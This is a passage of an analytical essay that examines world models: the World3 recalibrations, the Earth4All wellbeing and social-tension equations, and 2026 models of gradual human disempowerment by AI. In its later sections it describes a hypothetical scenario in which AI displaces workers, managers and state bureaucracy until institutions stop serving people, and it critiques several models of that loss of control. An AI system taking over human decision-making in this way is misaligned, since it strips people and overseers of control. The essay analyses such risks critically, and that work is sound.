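The data hardly determine the resource stock either. Nebel's search ended slightly below 1.0 trillion units when it started from BAU's stock, and between the two starting values when it started from twice that stock. The second result had only a slightly lower total error. Nebel acknowledges that the method can get stuck at a local minimum, a set of values that no small change improves although a better set exists elsewhere. All the runs in these tests still overshot and collapsed, which agrees with Heath and colleagues' finding that most random variations of World3 keep that pattern.

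### A date that passed

Nebel's recalibrated model collapses between 2024 and 2030, with industrial output peaking at about the time of publication. *Limits to Growth Update*, a blog post, summarises a newer evaluation, which found that the 1972 analysis had the right direction but that the change will be "later and more gradual". That evaluation is Warm (2026), *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, a guest article on Bardi's blog.

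Warm entered Nebel's values into the same program and obtained the same curves, in which industrial output slumps by 2025 at the latest, but the slump had not happened. He suspected that the pandemic had distorted the data for 2020 to 2022, and changed only the initial resource stock, from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units. With this value, the model's industrial output best matched motor vehicle production, which peaked in 2017 and 2025.

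Warm found a later peak but not a more gradual decline. He wrote that renewable energy might flatten the curves, while decaying bridges, railways and buildings might steepen them, and concluded that he could not judge.

Warm's calculation is weak support for the direction as well. He chose the resource stock to make the model fit, so the fit does not test the model. A modeller could keep predicting a collapse for a long time by raising the stock whenever one failed to occur. Vehicle production is also a narrow proxy for industry, and Warm thinks subsidies for electric cars raised the 2025 peak. He compared three values for the stock and found that vehicle production could still match the model's projection for any of them, depending on the figures for 2026 to 2028.

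The absence of the predicted slump is more informative than the new fit. It counts against Nebel's parameter values and shows that a good match with fifty years of growth did little to help predict the next two years. It does not refute overshoot and collapse as the behaviour mode, since World3 still collapses with a larger resource stock.

### Why growth cannot test the decline

The data settle little, partly because the scenarios overlap and partly because much simpler models also fit the rise in population. Current estimates put the world's population at about 3.7 billion in 1970, 4.4 billion in 1980, 5.3 billion in 1990, 6.1 billion in 2000, 7.0 billion in 2010 and 7.8 billion in 2020. An exponential curve through the 1970 and 2020 figures has an NRMSD of 0.04, and a straight line through them has an NRMSD of 0.01. The recalibrated World3 has an NRMSD of 0.018 on yearly data. The straight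 line has an unfair advantage over BAU because it uses the 2020 figure, but Nebel also fitted the recalibrated model to data from these decades.

Neither curve contains any resources, pollution or feedback, and neither ever turns down. Fitting a straight line or exponential to each of Nebel's eight series would take 16 numbers, fewer than the 21 that Nebel's table lists as changed. World3's defenders could answer that the model explains the eight series together, while separate curves explain nothing. That is an advantage, but the size of the error does not measure it. Turner, Herrington and Nebel compared World3's scenarios with one another and not with a simple benchmark, so their scores do not show how much the feedback loops contribute to the match.

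The proxies are weakest for resources and pollution, the two sectors that cause the collapse. Nebel used fossil fuel consumption as the proxy for resources, which measures how fast the world burns fuel rather than how much is left. In World3, extraction becomes expensive as the amount left shrinks. Turner estimated that amount, but his range was too wide to decide between the scenarios.

CO2, the proxy for pollution, damages crops and health mainly through the climate, while World3 assumes that persistent pollutants reduce soil fertility and lifespan directly. If CO2 above its 1900 level is a fair measure of World3's pollution index, pollution is now four to five times as high as in 1970. In the model, pollution at that level barely shortens lives but destroys 4 to 5 percent of soil fertility a year. With the eight-year recovery time that the model uses when food is at subsistence, fertility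 should be about 20 percent lower than in 1970. The loss would be smaller in a better-fed world, which in the model spends more on maintaining its land. Soil scientists could look for such a loss, but they would have to separate it from the effects of fertilizer, better seeds and erosion, and a comparison of total food supply cannot do that.

Even perfect data on the growth phase would not show whether World3 is right about the decline. Nebel warns that the recalibrated relationships are valid only for the "rising edge" of the curves. Many of these relationships are social and economic, and people would probably change them in a collapse, but World3 holds them constant. The 1972 team had said something similar about its own runs. The warning also limits Nebel's conclusion that the data point to a collapse caused by resource depletion, since Nebel advises against drawing conclusions from the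 curves beyond the turning point.

### What would separate the scenarios

The coming decade should be more informative, because the scenarios now diverge. By Warm's reading, industrial output peaks in about 2020 in BAU and 2035 in BAU2. If world industrial output per person is still growing in the early 2030s, BAU with its published resource stock will be wrong by more than a decade. A fall would count in its favour only if it lasted longer than an ordinary recession, because industrial production also dropped during the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, and World3 cannot represent either kind of event.

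A lasting fall in industrial output would not be enough to confirm World3's depletion mechanism, since wars or bad policy could also cause one. If BAU is right, extraction's share of capital should climb steeply once about half the resources are gone. Extrapolating Turner's lower resource estimate puts the first noticeable increase at about 2030. Statisticians already record how much countries invest in mines, wells and pipelines, so they could look for this increase without knowing how much oil or copper remains underground. If industry shrank while the share stayed low, something other than that mechanism would be responsible.

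Evidence for BAU2 would instead be harvests that fall because of pollution or climate change even though farmers use as much fertilizer and machinery as before. CT and BAU2 were almost identical over the years Herrington compared, but they differ sharply in emissions. CT assumes that technology cuts pollution to 10 percent below its 2000 level by 2020 and 48 percent below it by 2040. Global CO2 emissions rose between 2000 and 2020, so CT already looks too optimistic if CO2 is the measure. The test for SW is whether societies deliberately limit industrial output while they expand health care and education.

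Population is likely to be the most misleading indicator. Turner extrapolated the trends in births and deaths and found that they might meet within a decade of 2030, which would end population growth without any disaster. In World3's collapse, population falls because the death rate rises. A peak in world population caused by smaller families would therefore not be evidence of collapse. The crude death rate is also a poor guide, because it rises as a population ages even if people are living longer. Life expectancy avoids this problem, and a decline that lasted well beyond an epidemic would be much stronger evidence for World3 than any of the matches found so far.

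## Social tension as a number in Earth4All

In 1973 Marie Jahoda of the Sussex group complained that World3 left out social change. Earth4All, a world model from 2022, includes some of it. Its main architect was Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*. The model accompanied *Earth for All*, a report to the Club of Rome for the earlier book's fiftieth anniversary. It runs from 1980 to 2100 and calculates inequality, wellbeing, trust and social tension along with population, output and climate.

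### The wellbeing index

In *The Earth4All model of human wellbeing on a finite planet towards 2100*, Randers and Collste (2022) judge the future by the average wellbeing of the "working majority". They divide people into workers, who spend most of what they earn, and owners, who have money left to invest. They define inequality as owners' total after-tax income divided by workers' total after-tax income.

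Stoknes, Collste and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth4All scenarios*, took the components of the index from the Wellbeing Economy Alliance, which wants wellbeing to replace output as the goal of policy. The equations are in the supplement by Stoknes and colleagues:

wellbeing = (0.5 × income + 0.5 × public spending) × inequality × warming × progress

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Income | exp(0.5 + ln(income per worker / $15,000)) |
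| Public spending | exp(0.7 + ln(spending per person / $3,000)) |
| Inequality | 1 − 0.6 × (inequality / 0.5 − 1) |
| Warming | 1 − 0.58 × (warming in °C − 1), but at least 0.2 and at most 1 |
| Progress | 1 + 6 × (progress − 0.02) |

The model also multiplies the progress part by a small correction for the share of people who work. The numbers 0.6, 0.58 and 6 act as weights. At 2°C of warming, the warming part is 0.42, so people need 2.4 times as much income and public spending to be as well off as at 1°C. Above about 2.4°C, the warming part stays at 0.2, so further warming does not lower the index directly.

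The first two formulas seem to contain a mistake. The exponential cancels the logarithm, which leaves 1.65 × income / $15,000, so doubling a worker's income doubles this part of the index, however rich the worker already is. Randers and Collste say that extra income adds less and less to wellbeing, and the supplement labels 0.5 and 0.7 "diminishing return", but these numbers would produce diminishing returns only if they were exponents.

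### From progress to social tension

Progress is the growth rate of the wellbeing index itself, measured with a delay of nine years. It determines social tension:

social tension = 1 − 15 × (progress − 0.02)

Tension is 1 when measured progress is 2 percent a year, the rate labelled acceptable in the model. When wellbeing is constant, tension is 1.3, which is also the value assumed for 1980. When measured progress is −1 percent, tension is 1.45. The level of wellbeing makes no difference, so a miserable society and a contented one are equally tense if wellbeing is constant in both. The 2 percent standard is also demanding, because the delay in measuring progress means that wellbeing has to grow by about 2.4 percent a year to meet it, doubling every 28 years.

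The model calculates trust from two table functions, a device that caused problems in World3. The first rises from 0 to 1 as public spending goes from nothing to 30 percent of output. The second stays at 1 until inequality reaches 0.6, then falls linearly to 0 at 1.2. The model multiplies the two results, and trust moves towards the product with a delay of ten years.

Tension and trust together determine how long governments take to introduce a policy:

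reform delay = 30 years × (2 − trust / 0.6) × (tension / 1.3)

With trust at its 1980 value of 0.6, the delay is 30 years if wellbeing does not change, 23 if progress is acceptable and 33 if measured progress is −1 percent. Trust has a larger effect, since the delay would be 10 years with complete trust and 60 with none.

Randers and Collste warn of a vicious circle in which falling wellbeing destroys trust, governments can do less, and wellbeing falls further, until society in some regions breaks down. The equations contain only part of this circle. In them, falling wellbeing raises social tension and slows reform, but trust depends only on public spending and inequality.

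### Two scenarios

In Too Little Too Late, societies keep making decisions as they did from 1980 to 2020. Output per person grows throughout the century, but wellbeing stagnates after about 2010, declines until about 2050 and then stays low, because warming and inequality outweigh higher incomes. Social tension rises while wellbeing falls. In Giant Leap, governments start five programmes in 2022, on poverty, inequality, women's empowerment, food and energy. Warming stays below 2°C and wellbeing eventually rises.

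The modellers set the difference between the scenarios by hand, through some twenty inputs. These are a few of them:

| Input | Too Little Too Late | Giant Leap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extra taxes that owners pay | 50% | 80% |
| Extra share of government budget given to workers | 0 | 20% |
| Extra reduction in fertility | 0 | 20% |
| Goal for renewable share of electricity | 50% | 100% |
| Goal for share of CO2 sources with carbon capture | 20% | 90% |
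| CO2 removed from the air in 2100 | 0 | 8 billion tonnes a year |

Randers and Collste themselves put the word "unrealistic", with a question mark, beside the carbon capture and removal that Giant Leap needs.

In Earth4All, social tension can change how fast a policy takes effect, but not whether governments adopt it or how ambitious it is. In Giant Leap, governments achieve 69 percent of the planned reduction in fertility after twenty years if the reform delay is 29 years, and 57 percent if it is 35 years. In Too Little Too Late, the planned reduction is zero, so the delay makes no difference. Stoknes and colleagues hypothesise that rising tension will make it harder to agree on long-term policies. The scenarios cannot test this, because Giant Leap assumes from the start that governments agree.

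### Halving the weight on warming

Randers and Collste write that changing the weights alters the level of the wellbeing index more than the shape of its curve, but a calculation with the index's formula suggests otherwise. The calculation uses illustrative figures, not output from a run of the model, for a world like that of Too Little Too Late. Between 2020 and 2050, income per worker rises from $15,000 to $25,500, public spending per person from $3,000 to $5,100, inequality from 0.6 to 0.7 and warming from 1.2 to 2.0°C.

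Income and public spending both rise by 70 percent, which alone would multiply the wellbeing index by 1.7. But the inequality part drops from 0.88 to 0.76 and the warming part from 0.884 to 0.42, so the index falls by 30 percent overall. If the weight on warming is 0.29 instead of 0.58, the warming part drops only from 0.942 to 0.71, and the index rises by 11 percent. In this example, the index rises only if the weight is below about 0.37.

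The table adds two cases in which 0.5 and 0.7 are exponents, so that income and public spending really have diminishing returns. The last two columns assume that wellbeing changes at a steady rate and that trust stays at 0.6.

| Weight on warming | Diminishing returns | Change in wellbeing | Social tension | Reform delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | No (as published) | −30% | 1.50 | 35 years |
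| 0.29 | No | +11% | 1.25 | 29 years |
| 0.58 | Yes | −44% | 1.65 | 38 years |
| 0.29 | Yes | −10% | 1.36 | 31 years |

Halving the weight turns the decline into a rise, and correcting the apparent mistake turns it back into a decline. The supplement gives no source for the weight of 0.58. Half that value seems no less defensible, especially since the model already counts the damage that warming does to productivity, capital and lifespan. The conclusion that wellbeing will fall and tension will rise under present policies therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weight.

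Almost any positive weights would favour the Giant Leap scenario in the long run, because it has less warming, less inequality and a larger economy. But this ranking follows almost directly from the inputs. Earth4All's *Science and modelling FAQ* concedes that nobody needs a model to defend the five programmes and that priorities depend on how one weighs the components.

### The 2024 review

The harshest criticism came from a member of the Club of Rome, Kristín Vala Ragnarsdóttir, an earth scientist at the University of Iceland. She sent the Club's presidents a review, *Earth4All system dynamics model (E4A) and Earth for All book (EarthforAll)*, in January 2024 and revised it in March. She wrote it with Harald Sverdrup and Birgit Kopainsky, both professors of system dynamics, and Hördur Haraldsson, an analyst at the European Environment Agency. Ragnarsdóttir, Sverdrup and colleagues (2024)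 conclude that the model is beyond repair and that the Club should withdraw it and every paper based on it. The Earth4All project hosts the review on its website.

Their main charge is that the modellers forced the results by choosing values for 2100 and writing functions that steer the variables towards them. The critics compare this to saying "it has that value of X because I say so!" They also write that many parts of the model have no connection to data or relevant research.

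The modellers replied twice before the March revision. Earth4All (2024) prefers to call the functions "guidelines". Most describe how birth rates, energy use, savings and other quantities varied with output per person in ten world regions from 1980 to 2020, and the model assumes that people who reach the same income in future will behave the same way. The team adds that the preset values for 2100 are the policies it wanted to explore, and concedes that the model does not generate all its behaviour internally.

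The answer about policies is reasonable for Giant Leap, since a scenario has to assume some policy, but the reviewers were right about other things the modellers imposed. In both scenarios, a multiplier raises the number of children people want by a percentage that grows after 2022 and reaches 60 percent in 2100, to bring the model closer to a standard scenario from climate research. This lifts the lowest possible fertility from 0.96 to 1.54 children per woman. Stoknes and colleagues describe such adjustments as "a few limited parameter changes". For similar reasons, the team raised productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, a choice it now calls unfortunate.

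The charge about data is too broad, because Earth4All uses United Nations figures for population and standard international series for output, energy and emissions. Individual regions often deviate from the guidelines by 30 percent, but the guidelines summarise observations. The charge is much stronger for trust. Ragnarsdóttir and colleagues print the two trust curves and ask where they come from. Stoknes and colleagues cite studies linking inequality and low public investment to distrust, which support the direction of the curves but not their shape. The supplement lists the points on the curves without a source.

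Some of the other objections are weak. The reviewers say that an exponential function drives the wellbeing index, but the logarithm inside the exponential cancels it. They also ran the model past 2100 and found that the world's population dies out in 2203. The team replies that nobody should run the model beyond the period it was built for. The reviewers also complain that the model has no stock of trust, but the delay in the trust equation works like one, because each year trust closes about a tenth of the gap to its target. The equation does assume that societies regain trust as quickly as they lose it, which separate flows for gaining and losing trust would avoid.

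In the other reply, *Response to A scientific review of the Earth4All "model"*, Randers (2024) says that the book's message does not rely on the model and that the authors had essentially finished the manuscript before they generated the scenarios. He tells critics to build their own model and show that it invalidates the message. But if the message doesn't depend on this model, there is little reason why another model should overturn it. Earth4All's *Human wellbeing on a finite planet towards 2100*, which announces the 2025 paper, says however that the model "provides the scientific basis for the analysis and policy recommendations" of the book. If so, the gaps the reviewers found matter for the recommendations too.

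Randers suspects that the real disagreement is about raw materials. Sverdrup is helping to develop World7, a rival model that tracks them, while Earth4All has no stock of resources. Randers explains that materials cost only a small fraction of world output and that producers will find more of them or find substitutes. Economists said much the same to the World3 team.

### Better grounded or only different?

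Earth4All addresses part of Jahoda's complaint. It includes inequality, and its figures for income, taxes and public spending are among the best-measured quantities in any world model. The team published the model's equations, so anyone can find the weight on warming and change it.

But Earth4All relies on new guesses to turn these measured inputs into wellbeing, trust and tension, so the new variables moved the guesswork more than they reduced it. World3 treated society's response as fixed, whereas Earth4All makes the speed of that response depend on an index with no natural unit, a 2 percent standard for progress and two curves drawn through a total of five points. The largest social question, whether governments will act at all, is still outside the model.

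The new guesses are at least easier to check than World3's curves for extreme pollution, since they concern conditions people already live in. Pollsters have asked about trust in government for decades, and their surveys could show whether trust rises in proportion to public spending and starts to fall at a particular level of inequality. Randers and Collste compare the model's population, output and emissions with historical data, but they show no such comparison for wellbeing or social tension. Surveys would help less with the weight on warming. They can record how much income people say would make up for a hotter climate, but how much a wellbeing index should count warming is partly a question of values.

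## How models of AI-driven disempowerment get their numbers

Earth4All relies on guesses about trust and social tension. Models of gradual disempowerment also need guesses, but about how much say people have over the economy, the state and culture, which is even harder to observe. Researchers published several such models in 2026, drawing their numbers from very different sources.

### The hypothesis and its soft links

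Jan Kulveit and five colleagues put forward the hypothesis in 2025, in words rather than equations. Jedlička (2026) explains in *Why do we need social singularity?* that they expect humans to lose power gradually rather than in a sudden AI takeover. In their scenario, AI becomes better than human experts in many connected fields. It replaces workers and then managers, fills the culture with generated content, and runs an efficient state bureaucracy that no longer depends on citizens' participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change is effectively irreversible.

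Some quantities in this account already have statistics, or could have them. The effects of one quantity on another mostly do not:

| Part of the hypothesis | What researchers can measure | What a modeller has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Share of income that goes to wages | How much influence over production people lose as this share falls |
| State | Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | How much less governments respond to citizens who pay less tax |
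| Culture | Share of new content that AI generates | How far this content changes what people value |
| Links between them | Spending on lobbying and campaigns | How much of a loss in one area carries over to the others |

In a model like World3, the effects in the right-hand column would be table functions. There is evidence for some of these effects, but it is ambiguous. Norway and Saudi Arabia both earn a great deal from oil and depend less on taxing wages than most states do, but Norway is a democracy and Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy. A modeller could draw a steep curve or a nearly flat one for the second row and cite a country in support of either.

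### A decline with no recovery

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models one part of the process. The argument is that AI-run media promote whatever is most alarming at the moment, so governments spend their money and experts on visible crises. They neglect prevention, hand more decisions to AI, and lose the people who could take those decisions back. The central variable is human decision-making capacity, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change what an AI system recommends. With the baseline rates, the equation is

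next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × delegation − 0.09 if capacity goes unused)

Delegation is the share of decisions that AI makes without human deliberation. If an institution delegates every decision and leaves its capacity unused, it loses 17 percent of its remaining capacity each year.

Sahoo tries three sets of rates. Capacity passes a threshold of irreversibility after 40 to 50 years with the slowest rates, 15 to 20 with the baseline and 8 to 12 with the fastest. Because the threshold appears in all three runs, Sahoo calls its existence robust and "not an artifact of specific parameters".

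The equation has no term for hiring, training, learning or anything else that could increase capacity, so the bracket is never more than 1 and capacity can only fall or stay the same. If delegation never drops below some level d above zero, capacity after t years is at most (1 − 0.08d)^t of its initial value, which eventually falls below any threshold above zero. The same is true if 0.08 is replaced by any other positive erosion rate. Changing the rates can therefore affect only when capacity falls below the threshold, not whether it does, so the three runs add no evidence that the outcome is robust. The criticism "Malthus in, Malthus out" fits this equation better than it fits World3, where population and capital can grow.

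The threshold doesn't come from the equation either. Capacity follows the same rule above it and below it, and the claim that recovery becomes impossible there is an assumption in the text. Sahoo gives no value for the threshold, although the dates depend on it as much as on the rates. With full delegation and unused capacity, the printed equation gives these crossing times:

| Threshold (share of initial capacity) | Slow rates (3% + 2%) | Baseline (8% + 9%) | Fast rates (15% + 15%) |
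|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 20% | 31 years | 9 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 45 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| 5% | 58 years | 16 years | 8 years |

A threshold of about 5 percent comes closest to the published dates for the baseline and fast rates. If institutions also rebuild a fraction r of their missing capacity each year, capacity under the baseline losses settles at r / (r + 0.17). Rebuilding 1 percent a year keeps it at 5.6 percent of the full level, so it never crosses the threshold. Institutions with so little capacity would still be in a terrible state, but this small change to the equation removes the "irreversibility".

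Sahoo also reports that ordinary safeguards, such as registers where people can contest AI decisions, delay the threshold but do not prevent it. This follows from the form of the equation, since a safeguard that lowers the rate of loss but leaves it positive can only slow the decline. Separately funded prevention agencies and compulsory human deliberation do better, and one graph shows capacity recovering under the full package. The printed equation cannot produce that recovery, so the graph must rest on something else. Sahoo also does not specify the function that determines delegation, stating only that it rises with public outrage and falls with capacity, so readers cannot check it as they eventually could check World3's curves.

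### Where the thresholds come from

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, include the missing term. The three electrical engineers, who work at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, describe human capability H and delegation D with two equations. Both variables run from 0 to 1:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do themselves and forget in proportion to what they delegate. Learning is slow for beginners, who have little skill to build on, and for experts, who have little left to learn. The constant ε lets people with no skill left start learning again. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability K is higher than their own and when the average delegation in the population, D̄, is higher. The baseline values are 0.05 for the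 learning rate α, 0.03 for the forgetting rate β, 0.01 for ε, and 0.5 for both the sensitivity γ and the social pressure δ.

This system has two stable states when K is below 1. People are either fully capable and delegate nothing, or they can do nothing and delegate everything. Which state they reach depends on where they start. At K = 1 the first state stops being stable, leaving full delegation as the only stable state.

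The threshold in the abstract is lower, at about 0.85. Park and colleagues found it by simulating 200 time steps for 100 people whose behaviour varied randomly. Average capability at the end stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They define the threshold as the value of K at which average final capability falls most steeply.

Every falling curve has a steepest point, so finding one for all the tested parameter values proves little. The steepness is more informative, because capability drops by up to 12 percentage points when K rises by one point. But where the steepest point falls depends on the starting values. When γ and δ are equal, delegation grows if K is greater than H − D. The simulated people start with capability of about 0.8 and delegation of 0.1, so delegation begins to rise if K is above 0.7. If they started at 0.95 and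 0.02, K would have to be above 0.93. Park and colleagues ran the equations from that second starting point, without random variation, and found that people kept almost all their capability for every K below 1. The figure of 0.85 therefore reflects a guess about how skilled and how reliant people were at the start, as well as the properties of AI.

Two other numbers that affect the threshold are choices. A social pressure of 0.5 is meant to represent moderate peer effects, and a scope of 0.7 means that AI can do about 70 percent of the cognitive tasks in professional work. Scope does not appear in either printed equation, although the threshold is more sensitive to it than to most other inputs.

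Park and colleagues then measure K by dividing AI scores on four professional tests by the scores of human experts. The average ratio is 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1. By this measure GPT-4 had just passed the threshold in 2023, but if one accepts a later re-evaluation of its bar exam result, its average falls to 0.83, below the threshold. A ratio of test scores is an improvement on World3's pollution index, which had no unit, but it is still a weak guide to how much work people will hand over. Park and colleagues treat the ratios as upper limits.

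*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a threshold. In its model, people who rely on AI think less, the data that people and AI produce get worse, and later AI models trained on those data become less capable. Wu and colleagues report that once reliance passes a critical level, the healthy equilibrium becomes unstable and the system shifts to a state with little diversity.

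Their printed equations do not behave like this. If reliance u is constant, all three equations are linear, and the cognition equation settles at

H = (a(1 − u) + r) / (bu)

where a, b and r stand for cognitive growth, decay from reliance, and outside help such as education. For any reliance above zero, the whole system has a single equilibrium, and it is always stable. As reliance rises, cognition falls smoothly. With a and b equal to 1 and no outside help, H is 4 at a reliance of 0.2, 1.5 at 0.4 and 0.25 at 0.8. Wu and colleagues place the critical level where the data-quality curve changes most sharply, but in these equations that is simply the lowest reliance on the graph. They state clearly that the parameters are illustrative and that nobody has validated the model. That would be enough for a demonstration that collapse is possible, in the way Schelling's counters demonstrated segregation,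 if the equations produced the collapse.

### Where the rates come from

The World3 team admitted that some of its numbers were pure guesses. Sahoo instead cites sources for both rates, but they support them poorly. For a decline of 10 to 20 percent a month in unused skills, Sahoo cites an article on working memory, "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory", whose title suggests the opposite. One reference for the loss of institutional capability when staff change roles is an essay on superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

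Sahoo also supports an annual rate of 8 to 12 percent with monthly losses of 10 to 20 percent, although losses of that size compound to between 72 and 93 percent a year. The baseline of 9 percent may be a sensible guess, but Sahoo doesn't label it as one, which makes it harder to judge.

Sahoo also checks the model against the United States budget, where spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. The government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so this cannot be a drop from about 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending, as Sahoo states. The percentages probably refer only to the prevention and emergency programmes Sahoo selected. Governments delegated very few budget decisions to AI in those years, so the figures cannot show how fast delegation erodes capacity.

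Park and colleagues use better evidence, from four fields in which people had relied on a tool and then worked without it. They convert each result into a forgetting rate with the formula

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

| Field | Decline | Time | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy with AI assistance | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
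| Spatial memory and GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying with autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

They describe the rates as differing about 25-fold, but this compares rates per session with rates per week and per month. The colonoscopy rate is 0.085 per month, already 43 times the rate for pilots. The simulation uses 0.03 per time step, but the length of a step isn't stated, so readers cannot tell from the table whether that value is high or low.

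Some of the declines are themselves guesses. In the GPS study, researchers found a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory, which Park and colleagues convert into a loss of about 30 percent. In aviation, 38 percent of pilots failed basic tasks in a simulator, and Park and colleagues treat this as a 38 percent loss of capability in the average pilot. Students who used GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower than other students, but they may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. As Park and colleagues concede, each rate is also fitted to a single observation, so it fits perfectly whether or not it is correct.

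### Test scores in fifteen countries

A stronger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international study of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues took 102 average scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and used each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. They fitted the capability equation with three parameters: the learning rate, the forgetting rate, and a factor that converts capability into PISA points. The fitted equation explains 94.6 percent of the variation in the scores.

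Unlike Turner, Herrington and Nebel in their work on World3, they tested whether the data could determine the parameters. When they used only the average PISA score across OECD countries, a wide range of learning rates fitted equally well. The 15 countries differ enough in internet use to narrow the estimate to between 0.008 and 0.038.

Second, they compared their equation with simpler ones. Separate straight lines for each country explain 98.1 percent of the variation but need 30 parameters, and exponential curves explain 96.1 percent with 16. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so a lower value is better. It is 521 for the capability equation, 541 for the straight lines and 547 for the exponentials.

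The capability equation's better BIC depends on leaving its starting values out of the parameter count. The 15 countries began with very different scores, so the equation needs a starting value for each. It has only three parameters, so the starting values must come from the data. The exponential model also needs a baseline for each country, but its baselines are counted as parameters. Each parameter adds ln(102), or about 4.6, to the BIC, so counting the 15 starting values would raise the capability equation's BIC to about 590, worse than that of either other model.

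The fit also does not test the threshold. AI capability K appears only in the delegation equation, which Park and colleagues replaced with the internet figures. Students sat nearly all of these tests before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the results, like World3's growth-phase data, provide little evidence about the conditions in which the model predicts a collapse. Internet use rose almost everywhere during the period, along with many other things that could have affected schools. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show a causal effect.

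The fitted equation also gives an absurd result when run forward. In Sweden, where adoption reached 97 percent, it projects that mathematical ability falls by about 0.4 percent a year until almost none is left.

### Whether the loss is permanent

Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their supplement puts the time for capability to climb from zero to one half at about 2,000 steps. But this estimate ignores the way learning speeds up as people regain skill. If nobody delegates, the time to get from capability H₁ to H₂ is

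t = ln[(H₂ + ε)(1 − H₁) / ((H₁ + ε)(1 − H₂))] / (α(1 + ε))

With the baseline values, skill takes 78 steps to rise from 1 to 50 percent, and the team's sensitivity test gives practically the same figure. With full delegation, it takes ln(50) / 0.03, or 130 steps, to fall from 50 to 1 percent. In this model, people who start doing the work themselves therefore regain a lost skill faster than they lost it.

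The delegation equation keeps them from starting. When everyone delegates, social pressure holds D at 1 even if K is zero, so people keep handing their work to an AI that can do nothing. A real population would presumably notice that the AI had stopped working. Dependence could still last a long time because AI stays available and does the job better, or because the last people able to teach the skill have retired. The first is a matter of choice, and the model represents the second only through the small number ε.

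The remedies in the paper produce large relative gains but still leave capability below the 0.8 at which the simulated people started. When K is 0.9, requiring people to do 20 percent of their tasks without AI raises final capability by 92 percent, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. It takes a requirement of 40 percent to keep capability just above one half. Frequent AI failures also help, because they too force people to practise. If AI is unavailable a quarter of the time, capability ends at 0.35 instead of 0.13.

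Park and colleagues also consider whether people could put the time they save into other skills. In a version of their model with two skills, doing so raises total capability slightly while AI can do only one of them well, but people lose both skills once AI can do both well.

In a newer model, whether AI does harm depends on the parameter values. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) starts from statistical models that psychologists use to study ageing. These distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason in new situations, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills people accumulate. In the model, AI can strengthen or weaken either ability, as well as the effect of one on the other. If AI sufficiently weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge, the stable healthy state disappears. With other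 parameter values, the two abilities rise and fall in cycles.

This flexibility avoids the main fault in Sahoo's equation, but the outcome depends on parameters that nobody has measured. In one of the main experiments that Jolakoski and colleagues describe, 54 adults wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months. Those who used a language model remembered quotations from their essays less well, but this is not evidence of permanent damage. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline caused by AI "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

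### Counting who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to describe human influence without inventing a unit for it. Both are researchers at RAND, which published Allen's criticism of the world models in 1975. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome whenever they agree, and it is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. They propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

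In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten. Replacing people with AI systems changes them as follows:

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten coalitions in which people can decide on their own, even though people still hold four of the five votes. An auditor can work this out from the voting rule and the list of members, without estimating a rate or drawing a curve.

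The method also has an end state, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux offer this as a point from which to measure distance, which is more modest than predicting a date. Who belongs to the coalition matters more than how many coalitions there are, because a jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal coalition, made up of all its members.

It is hard to establish who belongs to a deciding group when influence is informal. Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways people can lose influence: organisations can remove them from decisions, AI systems can join the deciding group, or AI can choose the options that people see. In the third case, five people may vote freely on three proposals that an AI picked from a hundred, and a count of the voters would show complete human control. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading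 it would also count as a human decision-maker.

In an interview published as RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each system handles. These can all be measured, but a low override rate could mean either that people have stopped thinking or that the system is usually right. Organisations would also have to decide how to combine a thousand small purchasing decisions with one decision to go to war, much as World3's modellers had to combine silver with coal, so the method works best for one kind of decision at a time. RAND is developing audits that would apply the method to new AI models.

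Moon and Boudreaux can describe a loss of influence without saying how fast it will happen. That makes their work less useful for forecasting than a simulation with reliable rates would be, but no such simulation exists yet.

### A public that does not react

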